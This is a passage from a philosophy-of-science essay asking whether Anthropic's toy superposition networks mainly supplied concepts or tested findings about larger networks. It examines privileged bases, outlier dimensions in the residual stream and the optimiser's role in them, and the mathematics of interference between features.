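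Massimi's division applies only when someone uses the toy networks to think about larger ones. It does not apply to the 2022 paper's main claim, because that claim is about the toy networks themselves, which are not hypothetical.

Elhage and colleagues also present some of their results in a form that can be compared with the supersymmetry case, a diagram with a feature's sparsity on one axis and its relative importance on the other. It marks where trained toy networks ignore the feature, store it in superposition or give it its own dimension. This is also a parameter space, with two dimensions instead of 19. It meets all three of Massimi's criteria, since many networks contribute to it, each covers a single combination of sparsity and importance, and the boundaries appear only when the networks are considered together. But almost any systematic study of a model with adjustable settings would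 meet these criteria, so meeting them is weak evidence of a real likeness.

The important difference is that no measurement on a real network in 2022 excluded any part of the diagram. Particle physicists can turn each point on their map into a number of events and then check the number against a detector's record. To do the same with the toy diagram, researchers would have had to pick out features in a language model, estimate how sparse and how important they were, and see how the model stored them. They could not take the first step. Comparisons with what people had already seen in InceptionV1 and in language models produced agreement, but agreement with known observations did not rule out any combination of sparsity and importance. (Measurements on language models came later, and they raise problems of their own.)

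The linear control showed that sparsity without a nonlinear function does not cause superposition in the toy networks. This result does not restrict where the features of a real network fall in the diagram.

Even with good measurements, excluding a point on the toy diagram would mean something different from excluding a supersymmetric model point. At most one supersymmetric model point can match nature, so each exclusion narrows the search for a single answer. A language model presumably has many features that vary in frequency and importance, so they could occupy many parts of the toy diagram at once. The networks trained at 80% and 90% sparsity store the same five features differently, but they describe different conditions, so they do not contradict each other as two masses for the Higgsino do. Researchers applying the diagram to a language model would ask how its features are spread across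 the regions.

### Is the target actual after all?

The philosopher Philippe Verreault-Julien thinks that most models with supposedly non-existent targets have real ones. In *Representing Non-actual Targets?* (2022), he separates a model's content from its target. George Orwell's *Animal Farm* has talking pigs as its content, but one of its targets is Soviet communism. Similarly, a model can contain ether and have electromagnetism as its target, as long as scientists use it to draw conclusions about electromagnetism. He believes that a similar reading suits the models of supersymmetric particles, although he does not work it out. His reasons are that scientists plainly draw conclusions about the real world from such models, and that an account without possible or fictional objects is simpler.

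One of his examples is close to the toy networks. The Hawk-Dove model in biology describes imaginary animals that fight or give way according to fixed strategies. Its inventors wanted to know why real animals of the same species often hold back in fights, and whether natural selection acting on individuals could explain this restraint without appeal to the good of the species. Similarly, a toy network uses invented features to offer a possible explanation of polysemantic neurons, which are real.

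This description is persuasive, and it is largely compatible with the exploratory reading, even though a toy network with an actual target looks like an ordinary representation. Verreault-Julien describes what scientists reason about, while Massimi describes what they know about it. Researchers in 2022 could reason about actual language models while the superposition they attributed to those models remained hypothetical. Verreault-Julien's argument does rule out a bolder version of the exploratory reading, on which the toy networks were about no real system.

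### How could a model show that something is possible?

Massimi's account also faces criticism from philosophers who study how anyone can know what is possible. She concedes that there is nothing new in saying that models help scientists explore, but she presents perspectival models as distinctive because they use what is physically conceivable as a guide to what is physically possible. Philosophers have long disputed the step from conceivable to possible. Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff review several accounts of models that provide modal knowledge and find their underlying strategies of justification "strikingly convergent" with ones that specialists in modal knowledge had already identified. If they are right, a perspectival model gives scientists a disciplined way to conceive of things, but the familiar doubts remain about whether conceiving of something shows that it could exist.

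The supersymmetry case illustrates these doubts. A physicist can describe a squark of 800 GeV without breaking any known law, but an unknown law might forbid it. An engineer can compare a scale model with the harbour, but as Verreault-Julien notes, it is hard to see how scientists could judge a model's similarity to a target that is not actual. If a collider detector finds no squark of 800 GeV, physicists learn that there probably isn't one, but it does not follow that such a squark was impossible. According to Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff, existing attempts to say when and why a model can supply modal knowledge are preliminary.

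Massimi can answer with a weaker claim. "Possible" sometimes means that something could really happen, and sometimes only that it might be the case for all anyone knows. She allows for both meanings, and she often describes the result of the collider searches as knowledge of what might be real. In the second sense, the 310,327 points did start out as possibilities, since they met every requirement the physicists had set, and each exclusion shortened the list. This answer preserves the supersymmetry case but makes its modal knowledge rather ordinary, since that knowledge is then just an orderly record of which hypotheses are still open.

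The toy networks have one advantage, which is that we don't have to infer that superposition is possible from being able to conceive of it. A toy network that stores five features in two dimensions exists, so such a network is possible. We need no further theory of modal knowledge to claim that ordinary training can produce superposition in some neural network.

The claim that it could happen in a large language model needs more support, and the most natural support is similarity. In *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models*, Sjölin Wirling proposes that scientists build models as relevantly similar counterparts of real targets, learn by experience what is actually true of the model, and then infer what is possible for the target. If a vase breaks when someone drops it, one may conclude that a similar vase on the shelf could break too, even if it never does.

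On this view, a toy network and a language model have much in common. Both are neural networks that learn their weights by reducing a loss, and both may have fewer dimensions than useful features. But they differ enormously in size, and the experimenters made the toy's features sparse. They may also use different activation functions, which affected the results in Sachan's replication. These differences only slightly weaken the claim that a language model could use superposition, which requires only that its features could be sparse enough. They are a much bigger problem for the claim that its features lie in a particular region of the diagram, because that depends on how sparse the features actually are.

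The toy networks' resemblance to a supersymmetry model is also little evidence that they supplied concepts. Physicists already had the ideas of a squark and a neutralino before ATLAS selected its first model point, and the sampling helped them find out which masses had not been ruled out. Olah and colleagues had likewise described superposition two years before anyone trained the toy networks. On Massimi's account, a model can therefore be thoroughly exploratory without giving its users new concepts.

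## Did the toy networks chiefly supply concepts, or findings about a target?

The toy superposition networks gave researchers a demonstration of superposition in small networks and concepts for thinking about large ones, but hardly any tested findings about large ones. It is harder to say whether the concepts were the main contribution, because that depends on what later researchers took from the work and whether they already had it. Historians' and philosophers' studies of how experimenters form concepts show what a conceptual contribution looks like.

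### How experiments produce concepts

In July 1820, Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current affects a compass needle. Researchers across Europe easily repeated the experiment but struggled to describe what they saw. They were used to thinking in terms of attraction and repulsion, and the needle's behaviour seemed to fit neither. Friedrich Steinle, whose account of exploratory experiments Gelfert drew on, describes this episode in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016). The apparatus was only a battery, a wire and a needle, yet describing its arrangement often took half a page, with positions given by the points of the compass. Such a description fitted only one experiment and could not be generalised.

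By the end of 1821, researchers had two incompatible sets of concepts for these effects. André-Marie Ampère, in Paris, described forces between tiny elements of electric current, acting at a distance along the line joining them. Michael Faraday, in London, described lines of force and rejected action at a distance. Both men were responding to the same discovery, so a finding does not dictate the concepts researchers use for it, and supplying those concepts is a separate achievement.

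Steinle (1997) notes in *Entering New Fields* that researchers doing exploratory experiments often lack even a conceptual framework. Interpretability researchers in 2022 were better off because they already had the word "superposition" and a rough idea of what it meant.

Their situation was closer to the one the philosopher Uljana Feest describes in *Concepts as Tools in the Experimental Generation of Knowledge in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (2010), where concepts are research tools that scientists use to investigate something they still know little about. Feest and Devezer explain that researchers need at least a rudimentary concept of a phenomenon to establish that it exists, because the concept guides the design of their tests. The idea of superposition that Olah and colleagues described in 2020 guided the design of the toy experiments. Researchers could test for it by building a network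 with fewer dimensions than features and checking how many features it stored.

Haueis (2022), in *Exploratory Concept Formation and Tool Development in Neuroscience*, divides concept formation into three steps. Researchers give a concept its meaning by tying it to experimental conditions. They judge its significance by comparing those conditions with the world outside the laboratory, and they use instruments to tentatively fix what it refers to.

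His clearest example is the "bug detector" in the frog's eye. Earlier physiologists had tested frogs with small spots of light because they assumed that visual neurons signal changes in brightness point by point. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues instead showed frogs many kinds of objects, varying their size, shape, speed and path, while recording from single fibres of the optic nerve. One type of fibre responded only to convex shapes, so the researchers called these fibres convexity detectors. The fibres responded strongly when the researchers moved a fly-sized object in front of a photograph of a frog's habitat, but did not respond when they moved the photograph itself. This made it reasonable to think that the fibres help a frog catch its prey. With better microelectrodes and an electron microscope, the researchers could then connect the concept to a previously unknown kind of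 small nerve fibre.

On Haueis's account, Elhage and colleagues completed all three steps for superposition in the toy networks, where they had chosen the features themselves, but only the first step for large networks. They could compare conditions in the toy networks only loosely with those in large networks, and they had no tool for establishing what the concept referred to in the large ones.

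### A model that supplied a concept

Steinle and Haueis write about experiments, but models can also supply concepts. Gelfert's list of the exploratory functions of models omits this one, but *Exploring modularity in biological networks* includes it, along with raising new questions and constructing proofs of principle.

The paper's main example is a 2002 study of metabolism by Ravasz and colleagues. They treated the chemicals in a cell as the nodes of a network and the reactions between them as links. In the 43 species they examined, a few nodes were hubs with very many links, which suggested that metabolism is a highly integrated system. The nodes also formed tight clusters, which suggested that it consists of fairly separate modules. It was unclear how a network could be both highly integrated and modular.

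Ravasz and colleagues built a network starting from four nodes, all linked to one another. They made three copies of this group and linked the three outer nodes of each copy to the central node of the original, which produced a network of 16 nodes. Doing the same with the 16-node network gives 64 nodes, and the procedure can be repeated indefinitely. The result, which they called a hierarchical modular network, has both hubs and tight clusters because small modules sit inside larger ones.

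They then looked for the same structure in the bacterium *E. coli*. They grouped its chemicals into modules by how much their reaction partners overlapped, and the modules corresponded closely to known chemical classes, such as carbohydrates and lipids. Some module boundaries differed from those in standard diagrams of metabolic pathways, and the researchers said further work was needed to explain why.

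The model built by Ravasz and colleagues is a good precedent for the toy superposition networks. In both cases, researchers built an artificial network to show that a puzzling structure was possible, and gained a clearer concept of that structure. But Ravasz and colleagues had measurements of metabolism before they built their model, and they could apply the new concept to *E. coli* in the same study, which led directly to findings about a target. Elhage and colleagues could not take that step with their concept.

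### The exploratory reading as an argument

The exploratory reading of the toy networks rests on three premises:

1. In 2022, the toy networks had no measured target. Nobody had measured the sparsity and importance of features in a real network, which were the quantities that the toy experiments varied.
2. Later researchers took from the toy networks mostly vocabulary, quantities to measure and questions to ask.
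3. A model's main contribution is whatever later researchers mostly take from it.

If all three are true, the toy networks mainly contributed concepts. No published paper appears to make this argument, which combines the philosophical work on exploration with the interpretability literature. Steinle, Feest and Haueis did not apply their accounts to toy superposition networks.

The first premise is well supported, but it shows only that the toy networks could not provide tested findings about large networks. They could still provide predictions to test later.

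The second premise is the weakest. It rests on examples, because no one seems to have surveyed what researchers took from the 2022 work, and the examples are mixed. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, cite Elhage and colleagues for the hypothesis that networks store features in superposition, which is a claim about real networks as well as vocabulary. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* also goes beyond vocabulary by crediting the toy model with insight into real networks.

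A conceptual contribution may also be hard to see in later papers. Steinle observes that once researchers settle on a concept, they stop revising it and use it to ask further questions. Someone who writes about "interference" between features may therefore draw heavily on the toy networks without discussing them. This is a reason not to reject the second premise too quickly, but not evidence that it is true.

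The third premise needs a qualification, because a reader can learn a concept from a paper about a model without needing the model. The concept counts as the model's contribution only if building and training the networks made some difference to it.

### Three objections

The first objection is that Elhage and colleagues meant the toy networks as proxies for real ones, so the networks seem to be ordinary representations whose accuracy researchers had yet to check.

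A defender of the exploratory reading can reply that a model's intended purpose does not settle what it achieves. Ravasz and colleagues also built their network to understand something else, and it still supplied a concept. Another reason for caution, from Steinle, is that scientists write their published accounts from the position they reached by the end of the research. Such accounts are a useful starting point for a historian but a poor record of how the work went.

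This reply is sound, but if the authors' stated aims do not count against the exploratory reading, their stated doubts about what would carry over to real networks do not count in its favour. A defender of that reading has to rely on what researchers could do after the toy experiments that they could not do before.

A more serious objection is that a trained toy network is itself a neural network, so showing that it stores more features than it has neurons provides a finding about neural networks as well as a concept. Elhage and colleagues treated this as a real test of the superposition hypothesis. They reasoned that researchers could comfortably dismiss the hypothesis if neural networks could not represent more features than they have neurons, even noisily. Experience with linear models suggested that networks might well be unable to do so.

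The defender of the exploratory reading can accept all this, because the demonstration is a finding about the toy networks themselves, and the defender denies only that they provided findings about a separate target. But the demonstration is not a concept either, so ruling out findings about a separate target does not establish that the networks chiefly supplied concepts. The defender would also have to show that the concepts mattered more than the demonstration.

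The history of electromagnetism does not settle whether concepts or findings matter more, because each depended on the other. Ampère and Faraday needed Ørsted's finding to have something to describe, and that finding would have been of little use if researchers had never learned to describe it in general terms. Similarly, few people would have had much use for a concept of interference between stored features if the toy networks had dropped their extra features, as the linear model did. It seems better to count the demonstration as a separate achievement and limit the exploratory reading to what the toy networks contributed to the study of larger networks. The objection does not apply to this narrower reading.

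Someone might also object that a concept like phlogiston, which refers to nothing real, is not an achievement, however much research it helps to organise.

Haueis discusses a less extreme case in brain imaging. In 2003, researchers gave the name "default mode network" to a set of brain areas in which slow fluctuations of activity are highly correlated. Others have applied the concept in research on mind-wandering, memory, Alzheimer's disease and depression, and it helped to create a new subfield. Yet researchers still do not agree on what these areas do that would explain why the network turns up in so many contexts. Haueis concludes that the concept is widely applicable but has so far failed to identify a cause characteristic of some brain mechanism.

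So a concept can organise productive research before anyone knows exactly what it picks out. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Haueis counts the missing cause as a failure. The concepts from the toy networks are in a better position than phlogiston, since they at least pick out something in those networks. They might not apply to large language models, but researchers would still need the concept of superposition to discover that a language model does not use it. Even so, superposition would be a modest achievement if it failed wherever anyone applied it outside the toy networks, and later measurements on language models bear on whether it does.

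### An open definition of "feature"

Not every concept in the 2022 work was meant to be precise. Elhage and colleagues wanted "feature" to cover everything from a curve in an image to a famous person, and they found it hard to define. They considered three working definitions:

- any function of the input;
- a property of the input that people can understand;
- a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

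If any function of the input counted as a feature, an arbitrary mixture of cat and car would be as much a feature as cat. Requiring that people understand a feature would exclude any that a network has discovered and humans have not. *Toy Models of Superposition* tentatively uses the definition in terms of a larger network, and cites *Proofs and Refutations*, by the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos, to illustrate how important it can be to rethink definitions during research. In Lakatos's book, a teacher and his students discuss a theorem about solids with flat faces and keep revising their definition of such a solid as they find awkward cases.

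Leaving the definition open was reasonable, and it fits Steinle's view that concepts are flexible and provisional while a field is taking shape. It was also easy, because the experimenters decided what the toy networks' features were. For the same reason, the experiments could not help anyone choose between the three definitions. They show how a network stores features that someone has already specified.

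Williams and colleagues describe a different problem with the word "feature". Interpretability researchers sometimes use it for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge, and sometimes for the part of the network that represents that property, such as a neuron or a direction. Philosophers call the property the content of the representation and the part of the network its vehicle. The two are distinct in the toy network, where xᵢ is the content and the direction Wᵢ is the vehicle. This confusion is therefore separate from the question Elhage and colleagues deliberately left open, of what kinds of property should count as features.

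### Introduced, made precise or only spread

To judge the exploratory reading, we have to consider privileged basis, interference and feature phase change separately. The toy work may have introduced each concept, made an older one precise and measurable, or only spread one that others had already worked out.

The history of the bug detector shows why a similar name does not settle whether a concept is new. The physiologist Horace Barlow wrote about "fly detectors" in the frog's eye in 1953, six years before Lettvin and his colleagues published their results. But he used small spots of light on a retina removed from the frog, and he identified his fly detectors with nerve fibres that respond when a light goes on or off. Haueis argues that "bug detector" was a new concept because it came from different experimental conditions, which revealed that convexity was what mattered. He also says that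 it corrected Barlow's concept, which makes it sound more like an improvement on an old idea. Since there is no sharp line between introducing a concept and making one precise, it is more informative to compare what researchers could do with the concept before and after the change.

The 2022 work on toy networks made the existing concept of superposition precise, and measurable in any network whose features are known. Olah and colleagues had already used the term for the car feature in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues define superposition as having more features than dimensions. This definition also applies where individual neurons have no special meaning, as in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. With the toy networks, they could also count how many features a network had stored and see how the number changed with sparsity.

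Even in this case, the definition did not come from the training runs. Elhage and colleagues give it before they report any experiment, in the part of the paper that explains privileged bases and interference. They also rank four properties there that a network's representations might have, each stricter than the one before: the representations can be broken down into features, the features correspond to directions, there is no superposition, and the features line up with individual neurons. A reader can follow this ranking without knowing about the toy networks.

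The order of the paper does not prove that the authors had all these concepts before they trained the networks, for the reason Steinle gives about published accounts. Earlier publications are better evidence. If a concept was in print before 2022, the toy work did not introduce it. If earlier authors had also defined it exactly and could measure it, the toy work could at most have spread it, which a clear essay could have done without any networks. If this is true of all three concepts, the exploratory reading fails.

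## Did the toy networks supply the concept of a privileged basis?

The toy superposition networks did not supply the concept of a privileged basis, which researchers at Anthropic had defined in print almost nine months before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared. Their argument requires no trained network. The toy networks made part of the idea easier to check, but the concept proved most useful later, when researchers applied it to real transformers and found that it had led them to a false expectation.

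### The rotation argument

A basis is a set of axes for describing the points of a space. A layer's neurons provide one such set, but tilted axes would describe the same activations just as well. The neuron basis is privileged if something about the network makes its axes special.

In the basic toy network, nothing about its design does. The network's output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Let O be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Multiplying by O and then by Oᵀ leaves every vector where it started. If we replace W with OW, all the hidden vectors turn, but the readout uses the same table of weights, so the turn cancels:

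(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input, although its hidden numbers may be completely different. So it makes little sense to ask what the first hidden number represents. Word embeddings can be changed even more freely. Because the weights that follow them are separate, one can apply any invertible matrix M to the embedding and compensate with M⁻¹ in the next step.

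A ReLU on the hidden layer removes this freedom because it acts on each axis separately. Suppose the hidden layer has two neurons with the values (1, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating the vector by 135 degrees before the ReLU gives about (−0.71, 0.71). The ReLU turns this into (0, 0.71), and rotating back gives (0.5, −0.5) instead of (1, 0). The only rotations and reflections that still leave every output unchanged are those that only reorder the neurons.

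A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron represents, but it does not guarantee that features line up with neurons. A single neuron may represent several unrelated things.

### The concept before the toy networks

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, December 2021) already used the term "privileged basis" and applied the rotation argument to transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds its output to it. The layers read and write through tables of weights, so one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the tables to match without changing what the model does. The paper defines a privileged basis as one where some aspect of the architecture encourages features to align with the axes. It classifies the layers of ordinary neurons,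 called MLP layers, as having a privileged basis and the residual stream as lacking one.

The idea may be older still. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming that their conceptual points were new, and that many of them were explicit or implicit in other papers.

The rotation argument follows from how a transformer is wired, so someone could work it out on paper without training a transformer of any size. This counts against one possible defense of the exploratory reading, that the concept came from a different set of toy models, the transformers with at most two layers studied in the 2021 paper.

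By June 2022, the Anthropic researchers had also described how a privileged basis relates to superposition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compared neurons to bytes in a computer's memory. A processor has operations that act on whole bytes, so programmers tend to store one thing per byte instead of scattering its bits. Similarly, an activation function makes a network more likely to store one feature per neuron. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), published the same day, explained that the gains from superposition could outweigh this effect.

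They also tried to encourage features to align more strongly with individual neurons in working language models. They replaced the usual activation function in the MLP layers with SoLU, which multiplies each number by its share in a softmax, a function that gives most of the weight to the largest numbers. A feature concentrated in one neuron passes through almost intact, so (4, 0, 0, 0) remains about (4, 0, 0, 0). A feature spread over four neurons shrinks, from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear interpretation for 60% of neurons, up from 35%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. The researchers warned that the change might be hiding other features, because the models performed well only with an extra normalisation step after SoLU, and that step could scale the weakened features back up.

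So researchers had already defined the concept and used it to design an experiment on language models eleven weeks before the toy paper appeared. Publication dates are imperfect evidence, because the two 2022 papers share many authors and the toy experiments may already have been under way in June. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the SoLU paper saying that the toy paper reflected a much clearer understanding and superseded the earlier discussion. But the note is about superposition, not privileged bases, and the toy experiments are unlikely to be the source of a definition published in December 2021.

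### What a hidden ReLU does in a toy network

The toy work added a setting in which researchers could read from the weights whether features line up with neurons. The SoLU experiment relied on people to judge whether a neuron was interpretable, and they might reject a neuron because its feature was unfamiliar.

Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the hidden layer of the basic toy network, so that h = ReLU(Wx), and left the readout unchanged. Each entry of W can then be read as the strength of the connection between a particular feature and a particular neuron. In the trained networks, many neurons represented just one feature each.

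To see how this depends on sparsity, the researchers trained networks with ten features and five neurons, making each feature three-quarters as important as the one before. Such small networks often settle on poor solutions, so they trained 1,000 at each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss. As sparsity increased, neurons went from representing one feature each to representing a few, and then more. At some levels, the same network contained both single-feature and many-feature neurons. A privileged basis is therefore compatible with both kinds of neuron, as the SoLU paper had argued in general terms.

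Keeping the best of 1,000 training runs shows what the lowest-loss solution probably looks like, but developers train a large language model far fewer than 1,000 times. However, Elhage and colleagues reported that the typical solutions were often similar to the best ones.

They also admitted a more serious weakness, which they called a significant mark against the model. A network that only has to copy its input gains nothing from a hidden ReLU, and training tends to produce weights that make the ReLU irrelevant. If the hidden layer has biases, they become positive. Adding 10 to every neuron, for example, keeps all the values above zero, so the ReLU passes them on unchanged and the readout can subtract the 10. Without biases, a network with enough features can get much the same effect by averaging over many of them. The researchers went on to study a network that computes absolute values,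 which needs its ReLU.

When all the hidden values stay positive, the layer behaves like the original one, which had no ReLU, and rotating its weights again leaves the outputs unchanged. An activation function is therefore not enough to give a layer a privileged basis in practice, because the network also has to operate where the function bends. The 2021 definition misses this distinction because it considers only whether the architecture encourages features to align with the basis. Elhage and colleagues treated the result as a defect of the experiment, but it may be the only refinement of the concept that came from training the toy networks rather than from thinking about them.

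Evidence from larger networks remains mixed. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that networks have at least some tendency to align features with neurons, but calls the question "far from concluded" and cites the toy paper as one of several results.

### An expectation that failed

The concept also implies that if the residual stream's axes are arbitrary, none of them should stand out. Researchers had already seen axes that did, but had not treated this as a puzzle about bases. *BERT Busters* (2021) reported that disabling a few dimensions of the BERT language model seriously damages it, even though this changes less than 0.0001% of its parameters. The same study found such dimensions in other models, including GPT-2. Tim Dettmers later found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times those of any other.

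*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) asked why these outliers lie on axes, rather than the more obvious question of what they represent. A large feature pointing in a random direction would spread over all the coordinates, and in a stream with 1,280 dimensions, each coordinate would typically get about 3% of its size. The paper notes that the question about axes becomes obvious only to someone with a mathematical model of the transformer, and the concept of a privileged basis clearly helped the researchers ask it.

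They examined a language model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. Following Dettmers, they first counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. In a test on about 131,000 tokens, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 dimensions with outliers. They then looked for a measure that did not depend on an arbitrary threshold and chose kurtosis, which describes how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values:

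kurtosis = E[(x − μ)⁴] / (E[(x − μ)²])²

Here x runs over the coordinates of one token's activation vector, μ is their average, and E means an average. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like independent draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Adding up many such directions gives another bell curve, so if the features point in random directions, the kurtosis should be about 3. By contrast, a vector of 1,280 numbers with only one nonzero entry has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. A kurtosis well above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, though a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out.

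The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3. When the researchers randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, which confirmed that the extreme values depended on the choice of axes.

They then tested two possible causes. One was layer normalisation, which rescales activations and, in its standard form, treats the axes slightly differently from other directions. When they replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike, the model performed just as well and its kurtosis, if anything, rose.

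The other possible explanation was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and adding a large number to a small one loses some of the small one's digits, so it might help to keep large features on separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers rotated the weights of a finished model, and its loss hardly changed. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and another used a different rotation each time a layer read from or wrote to the stream. Both performed about as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

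In the model with a single shared rotation, the extreme values reappeared when the researchers measured activations along the axes the layers used for their computations, but with separate rotations they almost disappeared. This suggested that extreme values develop when many layers share the same axes during training. The main remaining possible cause was Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights, but Elhage and colleagues said they could not conclusively show that it was the cause.

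### Is the optimiser to blame?

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss. Adam also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose the gradient for two weights is always (3, 4). SGD moves them in the proportion 3 to 4, but Adam moves them equally, because 3/3 and 4/4 are both 1. With axes along which the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam would move only the first weight, and so follow the gradient exactly. Adam's path therefore depends on the axes used to store the weights, unlike SGD's.

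Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested this suspicion by training versions of GPT-2 with different optimisers. Kurtosis was about 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which also divides by the size of recent gradients, but only about 3 with SGD. However, the model trained with SGD also learned most slowly and predicted text worst, so it might have lacked outliers because it had learned less. To address this, the researchers designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing Adam's running averages. The resulting models had no outliers and performed as well as those trained with Adam. This is much stronger evidence that the outliers lie along certain axes because Adam favours those axes.

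Other work explains why certain values grow so large. According to *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Adam can turn shrinking gradients into steps of constant size, so the activations of certain tokens keep growing. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links outliers to how often tokens occur in the training data. But neither constant steps nor token frequency explains by itself why the large values lie on an axis.

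Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether the outliers serve a purpose. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to suppress them, calls their extreme size a preventable artefact of the optimiser. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that models use them to rescale the other dimensions. Many transformers divide each activation vector by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size. This step leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, but in (100, 1, 1, 1) it shrinks each 1 to about 0.02. The model then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, which averages about 1 but can be as small as 0.006 for outlier dimensions. In the example, a weight of 0.006 would reduce the outlier itself to about 0.012, so it would contribute little to the result apart from having shrunk the other numbers.

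Qiu and colleagues tested this mostly on models with 2 billion parameters. Capping all activations at 100 made training fail, and capping them at 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. Much of the damage came from disrupting attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. When they gave attention its own way of rescaling, training succeeded even with a cap of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003. They also added a small component that rescales activations after normalisation. In models with the modified attention, this reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss. The outliers therefore seem to do something useful, but a model that has another way to do it can work with much smaller outliers.

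These findings are compatible with Adam being the reason the large component lies along an axis. Normalisation responds to a large component in any direction, so the need to rescale could explain why a model develops one, while Adam could explain its alignment. The learned weights could also explain the alignment, since a model can use them to suppress a component only if it lies on an axis. But Elhage and colleagues and Kaul and colleagues both removed these separate weights and still found outliers.

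The disappearance of outliers under rotation also doesn't prove that they were useless, because a large component may survive in a direction that kurtosis does not detect. This happened in the 2023 model with one shared rotation. Researchers could check for it in the models trained with OrthoAdam by looking for the direction with the largest activations, rather than the coordinate with the largest activations.

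### Introduced, made precise or spread?

In the three-way test, privileged basis comes closest to being a concept that the toy work only spread. The name, the definition and the rotation argument had all been published by 2021, and the conflict with superposition by June 2022. The hidden-ReLU network let researchers measure alignment exactly, but only where they already know the features. Researchers used kurtosis to extend the concept to real transformers, and the justification for that measure depends on the geometry of random directions, not on the toy networks. The residual-stream study also changed the concept more than the toy networks did. The earlier definition attributed special axes to a network's architecture, and researchers now have to consider its training as well.

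Even the toy paper's role in spreading the concept is uncertain. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) cites the residual-stream study, not the toy paper, for the view that there is little reason to expect features in the residual stream to align with its axes. (The study started from that view but found axes that stood out.) One citation cannot show how most researchers learned the idea. Still, a defender of the exploratory reading would do better to drop privileged basis from the list of concepts the toy networks supplied and rely on interference and feature phase change.

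## Did the toy networks supply the concept of interference?

The toy superposition networks made the concept of interference more precise, but researchers had already been describing it under other names for decades. The networks showed that how much error an overlap between two features causes depends on the overlap's sign, on how often the features occur together and on whether a ReLU filters the readout. Interference therefore supports reading the networks as exploratory models better than the concept of a privileged basis does.

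### Overlaps and their cost

When a toy network measures its hidden vector h along Wᵢ to read feature i, the result before the bias and the ReLU is:

Wᵢ·h = ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ

The term with xᵢ is the signal, and everything else is interference. The matrix WᵀW contains the numbers needed to calculate both, with the squared lengths ‖Wᵢ‖² on its diagonal and the overlaps Wᵢ·Wⱼ everywhere else. If storage were perfect, the diagonal entries would be one and the rest would be zero. Researchers use "interference" both for an overlap, which is fixed once training ends, and for the false signal that the overlap produces on a particular input.

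A longer direction gives a feature a stronger signal, which Elhage and colleagues call the feature benefit, but it also increases the feature's overlaps with others. For a linear network with equally important, independent features, centred on zero and with the same variance, the expected error is proportional to:

Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Suppose there are five features and two dimensions. Storing two features at right angles and dropping the other three gives an error of 3. Storing all five with directions of length one reduces the first sum to zero, but the second is then at least n(n − m)/m, which is 7.5 here. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this bound from older work on vector packing. Shorter directions reduce the overlaps but also weaken the signals, and no choice of lengths and angles brings the total below n − m, which is 3.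 A linear network that spreads two dimensions over all five features can therefore do as well as one that drops three, but never better, and it can do as well only because the features are equally important.

### Why a ReLU makes some interference free

Elhage and colleagues analysed the ReLU network by splitting its loss according to how many features are active. With five features at 90% sparsity, 59% of inputs have no active feature, 33% have one and 8% have more. At higher sparsity, inputs with several active features hardly affect the loss.

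When only feature i is active, the readout for another feature j is ReLU((Wⱼ·Wᵢ)xᵢ + bⱼ). If the overlap Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative and the bias is not positive, the readout is exactly zero. Negative interference then adds nothing to the loss, whereas in a linear network it would add as much as positive interference of the same size.

Shi and colleagues compare ReLU and linear readouts for two on-or-off features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If each feature is on with probability p, a ReLU readout leaves a fraction p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained, which is 11% when p is 0.1 and 1% when p is 0.01. The best linear readout leaves half the variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

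Interference that is harmless when one feature is active can prevent recovery when several are. Three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, overlap by −0.5, so the ReLU recovers any one of them perfectly when it is active alone. If all three are equally active, though, their directions cancel and the hidden vector is zero, so no readout could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

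### The pentagon

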